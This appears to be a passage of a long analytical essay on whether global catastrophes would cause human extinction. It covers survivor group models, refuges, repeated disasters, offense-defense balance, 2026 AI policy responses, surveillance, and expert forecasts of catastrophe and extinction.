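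A population below 5,000 can grow past that number. A group of 300 people growing by 1 per cent a year would do so in about 280 years. Small size is therefore most dangerous if something keeps the population from growing.

The survivors might also start out in groups too small to last alone. Rodriguez estimates that if 800,000 people were scattered evenly over the world's land in groups of ten, each group would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. For groups of 100, the area would be the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Her calculation ignores oceans and mountains, which would keep groups apart, but people would also be drawn to the same rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and could signal with fires or home-made radios.

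### The group calculation

Rodriguez's main argument against extinction is that every group has to fail. If there are n groups, each has a chance f of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that nobody is left is

extinction = fⁿ

If a collapse killed 99.9 per cent of humanity, about eight million people would survive. A very pessimistic assumption is that each group of survivors would have a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If they lived in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction would then be 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. It would be 45 per cent with 80 groups of 100,000, and 92 per cent with eight groups of a million.

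It is hard to see why a group of 100,000 or a million people would have a 99 per cent chance of dying out, as the last two figures assume. In Rodriguez's worst case, 800,000 people survive. She thinks a group of 10,000 would have at most a 90 per cent chance of dying out. If the survivors formed 80 such groups, the chance that all of them would die out would be about 1 in 5,000. For a group of 100,000, she puts the risk at 80 per cent at most, and the chance that all eight such groups would die out would be about 17 per cent.

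The same arithmetic gives a rough check on her turning point. If each group has a 99 per cent chance of failing, extinction is more likely than not with fewer than 69 groups. That is about 7,000 people in groups of 100, or 69,000 in groups of 1,000, which is close to her range of 8,000 to 80,000.

A reader noticed that her calculation for the pandemic starts with four billion people, although she expects fighting to kill most of them first. Starting with far fewer people makes little difference. Ten million people in groups of 10,000 would make 1,000 groups. If each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 23,000.

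Splitting into more groups can improve or worsen survivors' chances. *Extinction time in growth models subject to geometric catastrophes* (2021) compares a single colony with several smaller ones in a mathematical model. More colonies mean more chances that one survives, but also more local disasters, each of which is more likely to wipe out the colony it hits. For example, if 8,000 people lived in eight villages that each had a 90 per cent chance of dying out, all eight would fail 43 per cent of the time, which is worse than living in one town with a 20 per cent chance of dying out.

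### When the groups are not independent

The calculation changes completely if something can kill every group at once. Call the chance of such a shared cause s. The formula becomes

extinction = s + (1 − s) × fⁿ

This cannot fall below s, however many groups there are. With a 10 per cent chance of a shared cause and a 99 per cent failure rate otherwise, the results are as follows.

| Groups | Independent groups | With a 10% shared cause |
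|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 93% |
| 80 | 45% | 50% |
| 800 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 8,000 | Practically zero | 10% |

For 800 groups, the shared cause makes extinction about 300 times as likely.

Not knowing how hard survival would be has a similar effect. For example, there might be a 10 per cent chance that farming after the disaster is so difficult that each group fails 99.99 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance that each fails only 90 per cent of the time. The average failure rate is about 91 per cent, and if 800 groups each failed independently at that rate, they would almost never all die out. But in the harder case they all die out 92 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of extinction is about 9 per cent. The risk comes from all the groups facing the same problem, which almost none of them may be able to solve, rather than from a single event that kills them all.

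Rodriguez warns that her calculation understates the risk to the extent that the groups' fates are linked. But she calls independence "a pretty robust assumption" in her worst case, because the survivors would live in small, isolated groups. The assumption holds for accidents, local droughts and contaminated wells, which are probably the main causes of groups dying out, but it holds less well for whatever had killed 99.99 per cent of humanity.

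Her estimate of 10 to 30 per cent for that case is far above the 1 in 5,000 she calculated for groups of 10,000. She does not explain the gap, but the higher estimate would make sense if she gave some weight to shared causes or to much larger groups.

### Dangers that reach every group

Climate is the most obvious danger that survivors would share. In the nuclear winter models that Rodriguez uses, temperatures fall by 10 to 30 degrees in the northern hemisphere but by only 5 to 10 in the southern. A nuclear winter would therefore affect survivors unevenly, and it would end within about a decade. The deliberate heating that worried the RAND team would be a much greater shared danger, because it would affect everyone for centuries.

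A lasting pathogen would have to travel between groups that have little contact. Distance would stop most diseases that only humans carry, but perhaps not those that animals spread or that survive in soil or water. Fear of infection might also keep small groups apart when they needed to merge. Rodriguez thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all avoid one another for a whole generation, because the disease would eventually die out and the benefits of working together are so large. That argument works only if the disease does die out, and animals might keep reintroducing it.

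Leftover weapons are dangerous mainly if the survivors live close together. Rodriguez doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could use weapons of mass destruction against groups scattered across the world. She is less sure about a world in which only part of Australia is habitable. There, one group might attack another without realizing that the fallout would make the place unlivable for both. One reader expects the extinction risk from war to come mostly from much larger future arsenals, with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon and billions of drones that hunt survivors, even in bunkers.

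A continuing attacker breaks the independence assumption most thoroughly. A drought in Chile doesn't make a drought in New Zealand more likely, but an attacker who has learned to find hidden villages in Chile can use the same methods in New Zealand. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that someone who wants no survivors can anticipate how people plan to survive. A well-known refuge would then be an obvious target, and a place nobody had thought of as a refuge might be safer.

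### Second disasters and later wars

Rodriguez deliberately left out extinctions that would need a further cause, such as a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation. One reader said such extinctions were what worried him most about a collapse. He also found it unclear what she had excluded, because she discusses weapons of mass destruction in the 90 per cent case but not in the other two. He thought her estimates were too confident if they were meant to include later wars and the use of such weapons.

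She expects survivors to stop fighting once there is enough food for everyone left. Sociologists have found that people mostly cooperate after disasters, though she points out that the people they studied could expect help to arrive. Two readers raised dangers that enough food would not remove. One answered that people also fight for power and revenge, and that billions of deaths would leave a great deal to avenge. The other added that groups may attack out of fear that others will strike first.

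The reader accepted that fighting with ordinary weapons would probably not kill everyone. But he thought survivors might regain the ability to use the worst weapons before they restored laws, treaties or a stable balance of power. He suggested a partial collapse could even be more dangerous than a total one, because some groups would still have working technology.

In the Wiblin and Harris interview a year later, Rodriguez said that a second, unrelated disaster, such as a supervolcanic eruption, was exceedingly unlikely to come in the few years when humanity was weakest. She expected recovery to take a couple of thousand years at most. Our species' survival for 200,000 years suggests that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, which adds up to at most about 2.3 per cent over 2,000 years. The risk may be higher for a few thousand weakened people, but it would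 have to be more than four times that limit for the total to reach 10 per cent.

This is a good reply about supervolcanoes, but it doesn't answer the point about wars, because the first disaster could make a revenge attack or the release of a stored weapon more likely. Nobody has a good estimate of how much this adds to the risk of extinction, and it could be more than the risk Rodriguez estimated. She acknowledges the danger of repeated collapses, in which humanity recovers each time without solving the problem that caused them.

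### Islands and emergency food

Humanity could survive a disaster if just one place escaped the worst of it. New Zealand has more than five million people, so even if 99 per cent of them died, more than 50,000 would be left.

Crop models predict that a nuclear winter would cut New Zealand's harvests by between 8 and 61 per cent, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*. If temperatures fell by 3 degrees, wheat in Canterbury, one of the country's main farming regions, would ripen about 40 days late, and grain further south might not ripen at all. In *Australia and New Zealand 'best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse'* (The Irish Times, 2023), the public health researcher Nick Wilson said the country would still have enough to eat after a 61 per cent loss, because it normally exports several times as much food as its people need.

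Wilson also warned against a false sense of security, because New Zealand no longer refines its own fuel and its farms depend on imported diesel, pesticides and machinery. He thought that if trade stopped, society might gradually collapse despite its food supply. That would be a disaster, but a population of five million with good farmland and a mild climate would die out only if something far worse happened.

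For pandemics, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* scores islands from 0 to 1 on 14 measures. Australia scores highest, at 0.71, followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58). These scores are not probabilities of survival, and they partly reflect a country's ability to preserve an advanced civilization, which is much harder than keeping a few hundred people alive. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) cites isolated communities such as Easter Island's as a precedent, but notes that tsunamis and bird-borne diseases can reach islands too.

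The broadest recent review, *No Place to Hide?* by Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), is more cautious. They drew on 152 documents about nuclear war, eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics and the loss of electricity or other infrastructure, and found no place resilient to all of these. Australia did best, but even there they considered continued trade essential. The qualities that help can also conflict. For example, isolation may help an island keep out a disease but make it harder to get fuel.

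Resilience here means that a society keeps its essential services and looks after its people. Humanity could survive in places that fall far short of this, so the finding is stronger evidence about collapse than about extinction.

Emergency food also matters more for saving billions of people than for preventing extinction. Jehn and colleagues report that paper mills, biorefineries and breweries could switch to making food if sunlight failed. A collapsed society would not have the working factories this requires, but a few thousand survivors could live on fish, seaweed, potatoes and stored grain. Rodriguez says that alternative foods are usually criticized as hard to produce on a large scale, which is a much smaller problem when there are few people to feed.

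Getting seeds to where they can grow may be harder. A reader of her study pointed out that cold-tolerant crops could probably grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter, but that farmers mostly plant them far from there. Without ships or long-distance cooperation, survivors in the tropics might have no suitable seeds to plant.

Researchers disagree about whether special shelters would add much protection. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe Karim Jebari's proposal for isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that would be continuously occupied. They also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that such refuges would make little difference, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already offer similar protection. Beckstead's argument is convincing for an ordinary epidemic but weaker for a danger that would ruin the open air or the soil, since isolated peoples need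 both and submarines have to surface for food. Refuges would be most valuable if they could survive disasters that would kill everyone else.

A settlement on another planet would be the extreme case, because it could outlast even the loss of the Earth's atmosphere. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) calculates the benefit of such a settlement as the chance that everyone on Earth dies, multiplied by the chance that the settlement then survives. If those chances were 1 per cent and 10 per cent, the settlement would reduce the risk of human extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. A settlement that needed medicines or electronics from Earth would have a much lower chance of surviving alone, and one that was unfinished when the disaster came would not help.

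## Lasting instability and how it might end

Someone who thinks a dangerous technology will spread could expect lasting instability for the foreseeable future. Disasters and disorder would recur for decades or centuries but never kill everyone. Such instability can still look like a stage on the way to extinction, because people who survive one collapse may have to face the same weapon again.

Murder already follows this pattern on a small scale. No country has eliminated it, but it doesn't threaten the species. For a much deadlier technology to settle into the same pattern, attacks would have to be bad enough to keep society disordered, but not so bad that they killed everyone or drove governments to do whatever it took to stop them. Attacks would be unlikely to stay in that range for long.

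Instability could end in extinction, stabilization, loss of the technology or permanent oppression. The likelihood of each ending depends on how soon the others might occur.

### Thirty-five catastrophes

If each catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity survives n catastrophes with probability 0.98ⁿ. This probability falls below one half at the 35th catastrophe, though the figure of 35 depends heavily on the 2 per cent.

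| Chance that each catastrophe kills everyone | Catastrophes until extinction is more likely than not | Time, if one comes every 50 years | Time, if one comes every 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | About 35,000 years | About 350,000 years |
| 2% | 35 | 1,750 years | 17,500 years |
| 10% | 7 | 350 years | 3,500 years |
| 30% | 2 | 100 years | 1,000 years |

Steinhardt's trend suggests that a disaster kills a tenth of humanity about once every 500 years. The 50-year interval is an invented figure for a world with many attackers.

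The shortest times in the table are unrealistic. Rodriguez gave a 10 to 30 per cent chance of extinction only for a disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people. Even if the 800,000 survivors' numbers grew by 2 per cent a year, the population would take about 465 years to return to eight billion. Another disaster could strike sooner, but it would hit a small, scattered population without much industry.

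Repeated catastrophes within a single century add less to the risk of extinction than one might fear. Five catastrophes, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, would make the century appalling, but humanity would still have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving it.

The calculation also treats the 2 per cent as known. The true figure may be equally likely to be 4 per cent or, if the weapon can't reach everyone, zero. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of extinction after 35 catastrophes is then 38 per cent, and it never passes 50 per cent however many follow. Surviving all 35 would also be evidence that the true figure is zero, and should lower people's estimate of the chance that it is 4 per cent from 50 to about 19 per cent.

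### A race between two rates

Repetition makes extinction nearly certain only if nothing else ends the series. Let e be the chance per year of extinction and s the chance per year of stabilization, given that neither has happened yet. If both stay constant, a year in which neither happens leaves the odds exactly as they were. Only the year in which one of them happens matters, so

chance that extinction comes first = e / (e + s)

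With e at 0.1 per cent and s at 1 per cent, this is 0.1 divided by 1.1, or about 9 per cent. (The formula ignores the tiny chance that both happen in the same year.)

| Extinction, per year | Stabilization, per year | Chance that extinction comes first | Average wait for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91 years |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% | 909 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 500 years |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 91 years |

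The top two rows give the same answer because only the ratio of the rates matters. A world that is ten times safer each year but takes ten times as long to fix the problem has the same overall chance of extinction. An estimate of the yearly risk therefore isn't enough on its own to determine whether extinction is the likely outcome in the long run. With no time limit, and no other way for the danger to end, the majority claim is true if e is larger than s and false if it is smaller.

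The size of the rates matters again when there is a time limit. With the rates in the top row, the chance of extinction within a century is about 6 per cent and the chance of stabilization about 61 per cent, which leaves a 33 per cent chance that the world is still unstable. For instability to have at least an even chance of lasting 500 years, the two rates together could be no higher than about 0.14 per cent a year, so both extinction and stabilization would have to be very unlikely in any given year.

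Technology can cause a great deal of destruction even if the chance of extinction is low. For example, if a catastrophe happens every 20 years on average and each has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, the yearly extinction risk is 0.1 per cent. If stabilization has a 1 per cent chance per year, there is a five in six chance of at least one catastrophe before it arrives, and on average there are between four and five catastrophes before stabilization or extinction ends the danger.

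These results depend on stabilization being possible. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it isn't, and the extinction rate never changes, the chance of eventual extinction doubles from 9 to 18 per cent. More than half of that risk comes from the scenario in which stabilization is impossible.

Stabilization may also end, when a treaty lapses or somebody invents a way round a defence. If each stable period lasts 1,000 years on average and the world then becomes as dangerous as before, extinction is eventually certain, but takes 11,000 years on average.

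While the technology is lost, nobody can build the weapon, so it can't kill everyone, but nobody is learning to control it either. If survivors rebuild the same kind of world after 300 years, extinction is still 9 per cent likely to come before stabilization. Bostrom counts technological regress as one way a vulnerability can end, but this would last only if the survivors never became able to build the weapon again.

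### Whether one catastrophe makes the next more likely

The calculations so far treat catastrophes as unrelated, but each one changes the world in which the next occurs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factor" for something that weakens humanity's defences but could not kill everyone by itself. A regional war, one of their examples, can end the cooperation that governments need to stop an epidemic or enforce a treaty, even if the war never spreads. Growing specialization is a slower-acting risk factor, because people who depend on distant suppliers find it harder to manage alone.

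A modest amount of clustering can make extinction much more likely. Suppose catastrophes come at random, once in 50 years on average, and each has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, or 20 per cent if the previous one was less than ten years earlier. About 18 per cent of catastrophes would follow that closely. Extinction would become more likely than not after 14 catastrophes, instead of 35 if the chance were always 2 per cent.

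In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that civilization could become easier to destroy even if nobody invents another weapon. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the systems people rely on will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is nearly certain to come. The danger comes from many useful inventions that depend on one another.

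In his simplest model, a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails with probability Fᵢ. The chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If every part has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a system with three parts fails about once in 330 years, while one with 1,000 parts has a 63 per cent chance of failing in any year. Manheim compares an old family farm, which needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, with a modern one that needs satellites, specialized chips and remote servers. A dairy farmer whose supply records are all online may not know what feed is left when the servers go down.

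Real systems have backups, but the backups may share a weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

Manheim says he would be wrong if new technology started to favour robustness over efficiency in every critical system, if society became so rich that backups cost almost nothing, or if engineers learned to find hidden weaknesses in advance. His argument also depends on failures being rare, because people notice frequent failures and repair the systems before they become too complicated to replace.

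This last condition limits what the hypothesis implies about repeated disasters. A world that suffers a catastrophe every few decades would have little chance to build the complexity he fears, and its people would be used to living without it. The hypothesis therefore gives more reason to expect a terrible first collapse than to expect each collapse to be worse than the one before. It is also mainly about collapse rather than extinction, since a failure of satellites and servers would kill few of the subsistence farmers who have never used them.

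There are also reasons to expect catastrophes to become rarer. Fewer people means fewer attackers, as in Cooper's model, and a ruined economy may be unable to make the weapon. People also learn from crises. The year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for emergencies and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

Even slow learning would help a great deal. If the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone starts at 2 per cent and falls by only 3 per cent of its value each time, to 1.94 per cent and then 1.88, the total chance of extinction never quite reaches one half, however many catastrophes occur. If it halves each time, the total stays below 4 per cent.

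But people don't always learn the right lesson. The First World War led to the League of Nations, but also to grievances that helped cause a deadlier war two decades later. Whether a disaster does more to encourage reform or further conflict probably depends on how much survives it. The destruction of one city would frighten governments that could still act, but nobody could apply the lesson if the governments themselves were destroyed.

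### Whether defence catches up with attack

Technology can bring stability only if defences improve faster than weapons. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides put in more effort. In one model, an attacker and a defender search software for flaws at random, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found and fixed.

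When an attacker and a defender both search harder for flaws in a program, the extra effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that still work. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and it reaches zero once the defender has found all 100.

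They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, since an army can march around a wall until the wall is complete. Both models assume that the defender can eventually cover every weak point and that a fully covered point is safe. The software result also assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime.

Missile defence probably doesn't work this way. If a defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its target, then on average one missile in ten gets through. That means one hit from ten missiles and 100 hits from 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever put enough interceptors in the sky to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

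They leave attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism to future work. Defenders can't prepare a vaccine for every germ somebody might design. But clean indoor air helps against any airborne germ, so biological defence may be more like the wall than the interceptors.

The programmer Vitalik Buterin, in *d/acc* (2025), wants to speed up defences of this kind. He imagines an outbreak in 2042 of a disease that, twenty years earlier, might have been five times worse than Covid. Buildings already filter their air, and cheap pocket devices detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the disease dies out within two months. The story is invented, but a defence that still works when 40 per cent of people ignore it is much easier to deploy than one that needs everyone to comply.

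The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* warns that a defence against one enemy can help another. In its example, a country builds impenetrable walls to keep out an invading army. A poorer neighbour has a stock of germs that it never dared to use, because the disease would have spread back across the border. The walls now protect the neighbour too, so it can attack with the germs.

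This objection is serious when governments threaten one another, but much less so when the attacker is one person with a biological weapon. The essay accepts that it is clear who the defenders are in cases like bioterrorism by a lone individual. Defensive technology therefore looks most promising against the private attackers people fear most when they worry about proliferation.

History is only weak evidence that defence keeps up with attack. Tabarrok finds it reassuring that the rate of deaths in war shows no obvious long-run trend, even though weapons have improved enormously. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between attack and defence. For example, deadlier weapons might make governments more careful, which could keep the death rate level even if defence had become hopeless, but such caution would not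 restrain someone who wanted to die.

A partial shift in advantage from attack to defence could also make things worse before a larger shift makes them better. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two armed states and finds that they do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. With a moderate attack advantage, the states need large arsenals to deter each other, and if they fight anyway, the war is large. When attack has a big advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and smaller, though this is not reassuring if a single attack can spread worldwide.

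### Whether the danger ever ends

Toby Ord calls the present period "the precipice", and the astronomer Carl Sagan called it a time of perils. Ord thinks humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to avoid doing so. He thinks this can't last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either fix the problem or destroy itself.

If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity would have a 69 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for two centuries, a 16 per cent chance for ten and about a 3 per cent chance for twenty. Anyone who believes the risk is that high and also expects a long future must therefore expect the risk to fall soon and by a lot.

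The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there are good reasons to expect the risk of extinction to fall sharply. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will presumably be even more powerful. Toby Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks this argument lacks detail. He calculates that if a country with 5 per cent of the world's people began to act in everyone's interests, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. That would be a big improvement, but a long future requires the risk to fall by a much larger factor.

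Growing wealth is a more promising reason to think the instability might end. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In the model, the risk may rise for several centuries but then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

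Thorstad answers that the technologies people fear most, such as engineered disease, become dangerous because knowledge advances, regardless of how much people consume. Safety research can also create risks, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but each country benefits from the others' spending and so is tempted to leave the cost to them.

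In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) disagrees with Thorstad about whether space settlement is a reason to expect the danger to end. Rendall agrees that dealing with one risk at a time won't be enough, and suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without some "real game-changer". Thorstad objects that settlements would mostly protect against natural disasters, which are a tiny part of the total risk in Ord's estimates, and that for many centuries they would do little against an enemy who could follow people there.

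Thorstad's criticism is strongest against anyone who is confident that the danger will end soon, but it doesn't show that the danger won't end. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from some 70,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War to about 12,000, without a world government or a change in human nature. Decades of effort have reduced the danger but not ended it, since the remaining warheads could still cause a famine that killed billions.

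### What institutions did in 2026

If governments and companies act only after a catastrophe, the rate of stabilization before the first one is close to zero. Their recent response to AI is some evidence that they can act earlier.

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it would delay the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company is also holding back some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei wants laws that block models above certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match, but he calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

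If the yearly risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent, even six weeks with no risk would lower the total by only about 0.01 percentage points. The delay would reduce the risk further only if the company used the time to make something permanently safer. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the time available for each safety problem is shrinking.

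Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the company alone decides when it has done enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that a company that races in order to set a good example also makes its rivals race. Both criticisms are fair and are reasons to want rules that bind every company.

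The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for such rules on the same day. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he wants countries to agree on human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. The AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter that nobody has reliable evidence that present safety methods will work on much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he hopes for a deal among the G20 countries at their summit in November 2027, but admits that the world can't wait that long.

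He may not get it. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to say hello.

These steps count against the view that nobody acts until vast numbers of people have died, but they are weak evidence about a technology that has already spread. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, so a few decisions can slow them all down, but such decisions would not have stopped the thousands of people in Bostrom's story who had glass, metal and a battery at home.

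### Surveillance and the power to enforce it

When almost anyone can build the weapon, the remaining way to stop it is by watching nearly the whole population. Bostrom thinks a general defence against such inventions would need real-time worldwide surveillance, which in some cases would have to be in place before the invention appears. In one scenario he sketches, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for computers to interpret.

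Surveillance would have to be extremely good to prevent disaster. If 8,000 people each want to destroy a different city and the police stop 99 per cent of them, 80 cities are still lost. If the weapon can kill everyone, the police must stop every person who would succeed in using it. The police would also arrest many innocent people. A system that wrongly flags one person in 1,000 would flag eight million people worldwide to catch perhaps a handful who want humanity dead.

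Whoever ran such a system would have great power over everyone else. Buterin argues that where attack is easier than defence, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then stays in charge for ever. He expects a war of all against all to end in rule by the strongest. On this view, permanent oppression is a natural way for instability to end, because frightened people may accept a ruler they would otherwise resist.

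Including permanent oppression as a third possible outcome makes extinction less likely without making the future better. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent for extinction, 1 per cent for stabilization and 0.5 per cent for permanent oppression, including oppression lowers the chance that extinction comes first from 9 to 6 per cent. But oppression has a 31 per cent chance of coming first, so the chance of an existential catastrophe of either kind rises from 9 to about 37 per cent.

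No tyranny has lasted forever. Past ones ended when a ruler died without a capable heir, a foreign army invaded or soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. A world government would have no foreign enemies and might use machines instead of soldiers, so past tyrannies may be a poor guide to how long it would last. Democracies are also at risk. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wants democratic countries to pass new laws protecting civil liberties from abuses of powerful AI, and to be very cautious about using it for surveillance.

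Humanity might still go extinct under a single world authority. Buterin points out that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He notes that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. A world government's mistake could harm everyone instead of one region, and no independent country would be left to object. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also describe a society that loses the ability to adapt to new circumstances and dies out because of it, perhaps thousands of years later.

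Narrower controls avoid much of this. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a machine for it. He also suggests that some laboratories should check the backgrounds of their staff. Buterin would consider fitting industrial AI chips with a lock that needs weekly approval from three international bodies. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could halt all large-scale AI at once but could not single out a country or company.

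Controls like these work only while a weapon depends on something scarce, such as enriched uranium, made-to-order DNA or advanced chips. If a weapon needed only common materials, as in Bostrom's story, the only thing left to monitor would be people.

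## What forecasters and experts estimate

Several organizations have asked experts to estimate the risk of a global catastrophe. The newest large survey is from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026.

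In one question, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people die within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert puts that chance at 10 per cent, and the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 per cent.

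The published summary gives no separate figure for extinction. But a sudden extinction would also count as a catastrophe, so the median expert's estimate of its probability this century should be at most 15 per cent, even if AI progress is rapid. That is well below the 50 per cent threshold for calling extinction more likely than not.

The median expert gives a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Panel members disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10 per cent threshold, partly because some expected governments to impose safeguards after earlier warnings.

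### The 2022 tournament

The most detailed forecasts that separate catastrophe from extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and disease. A catastrophe meant more than 10 per cent of people dying within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

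Participants first made forecasts on their own, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organizers later merged the two kinds of team, and finally showed everyone the other teams' forecasts and arguments. Participants could change their forecasts at each stage. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024).

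The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would be settled by 2030. For later dates, they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, because they could not reward a correct prediction of extinction.

The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent for catastrophe and 1 per cent for extinction. The two groups continued to disagree on most risks, despite the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

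Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if people had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear that events would prove them wrong. The format may also have contributed. One participant recalled that replies to his written comments often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details.

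### Which disasters would leave nobody

Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough probability of extinction given a catastrophe. The AI figures come from an article Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the figures for nuclear war, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives those for pathogens. All are medians for 2100.

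| Cause | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Ratio | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20% | 6% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| AI | 12% | 3% | 25% | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 7% | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 33% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

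The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. That fits the famine studies, in which even a very large nuclear war leaves hundreds of millions of people alive. An AI might search for survivors, although some forecasters doubted that it would make the effort to kill millions of people in remote places.

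The experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether an AI catastrophe will happen and whether anyone would survive a catastrophe caused by engineered pathogens. The experts thought an AI catastrophe nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' ratios of extinction risk to catastrophe risk were fairly close. For engineered pathogens, the experts' estimate of catastrophe risk was about four times the superforecasters', but their ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk was 27 times as high.

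These ratios are only rough, because a ratio of two medians may not match any individual's view. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 2, 10 and 20 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 1, 0.1 and 8 per cent, respectively. The medians are 10 and 1 per cent, which gives a ratio of 10 per cent, but the three people's own ratios are 50, 1 and 40 per cent.

The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroids total less than 0.5 per cent, but their median for extinction from any cause is 1 per cent. They may have been worried about causes that weren't on the list, but the gap could also arise because the medians for separate risks don't necessarily add up to the median for the total risk.

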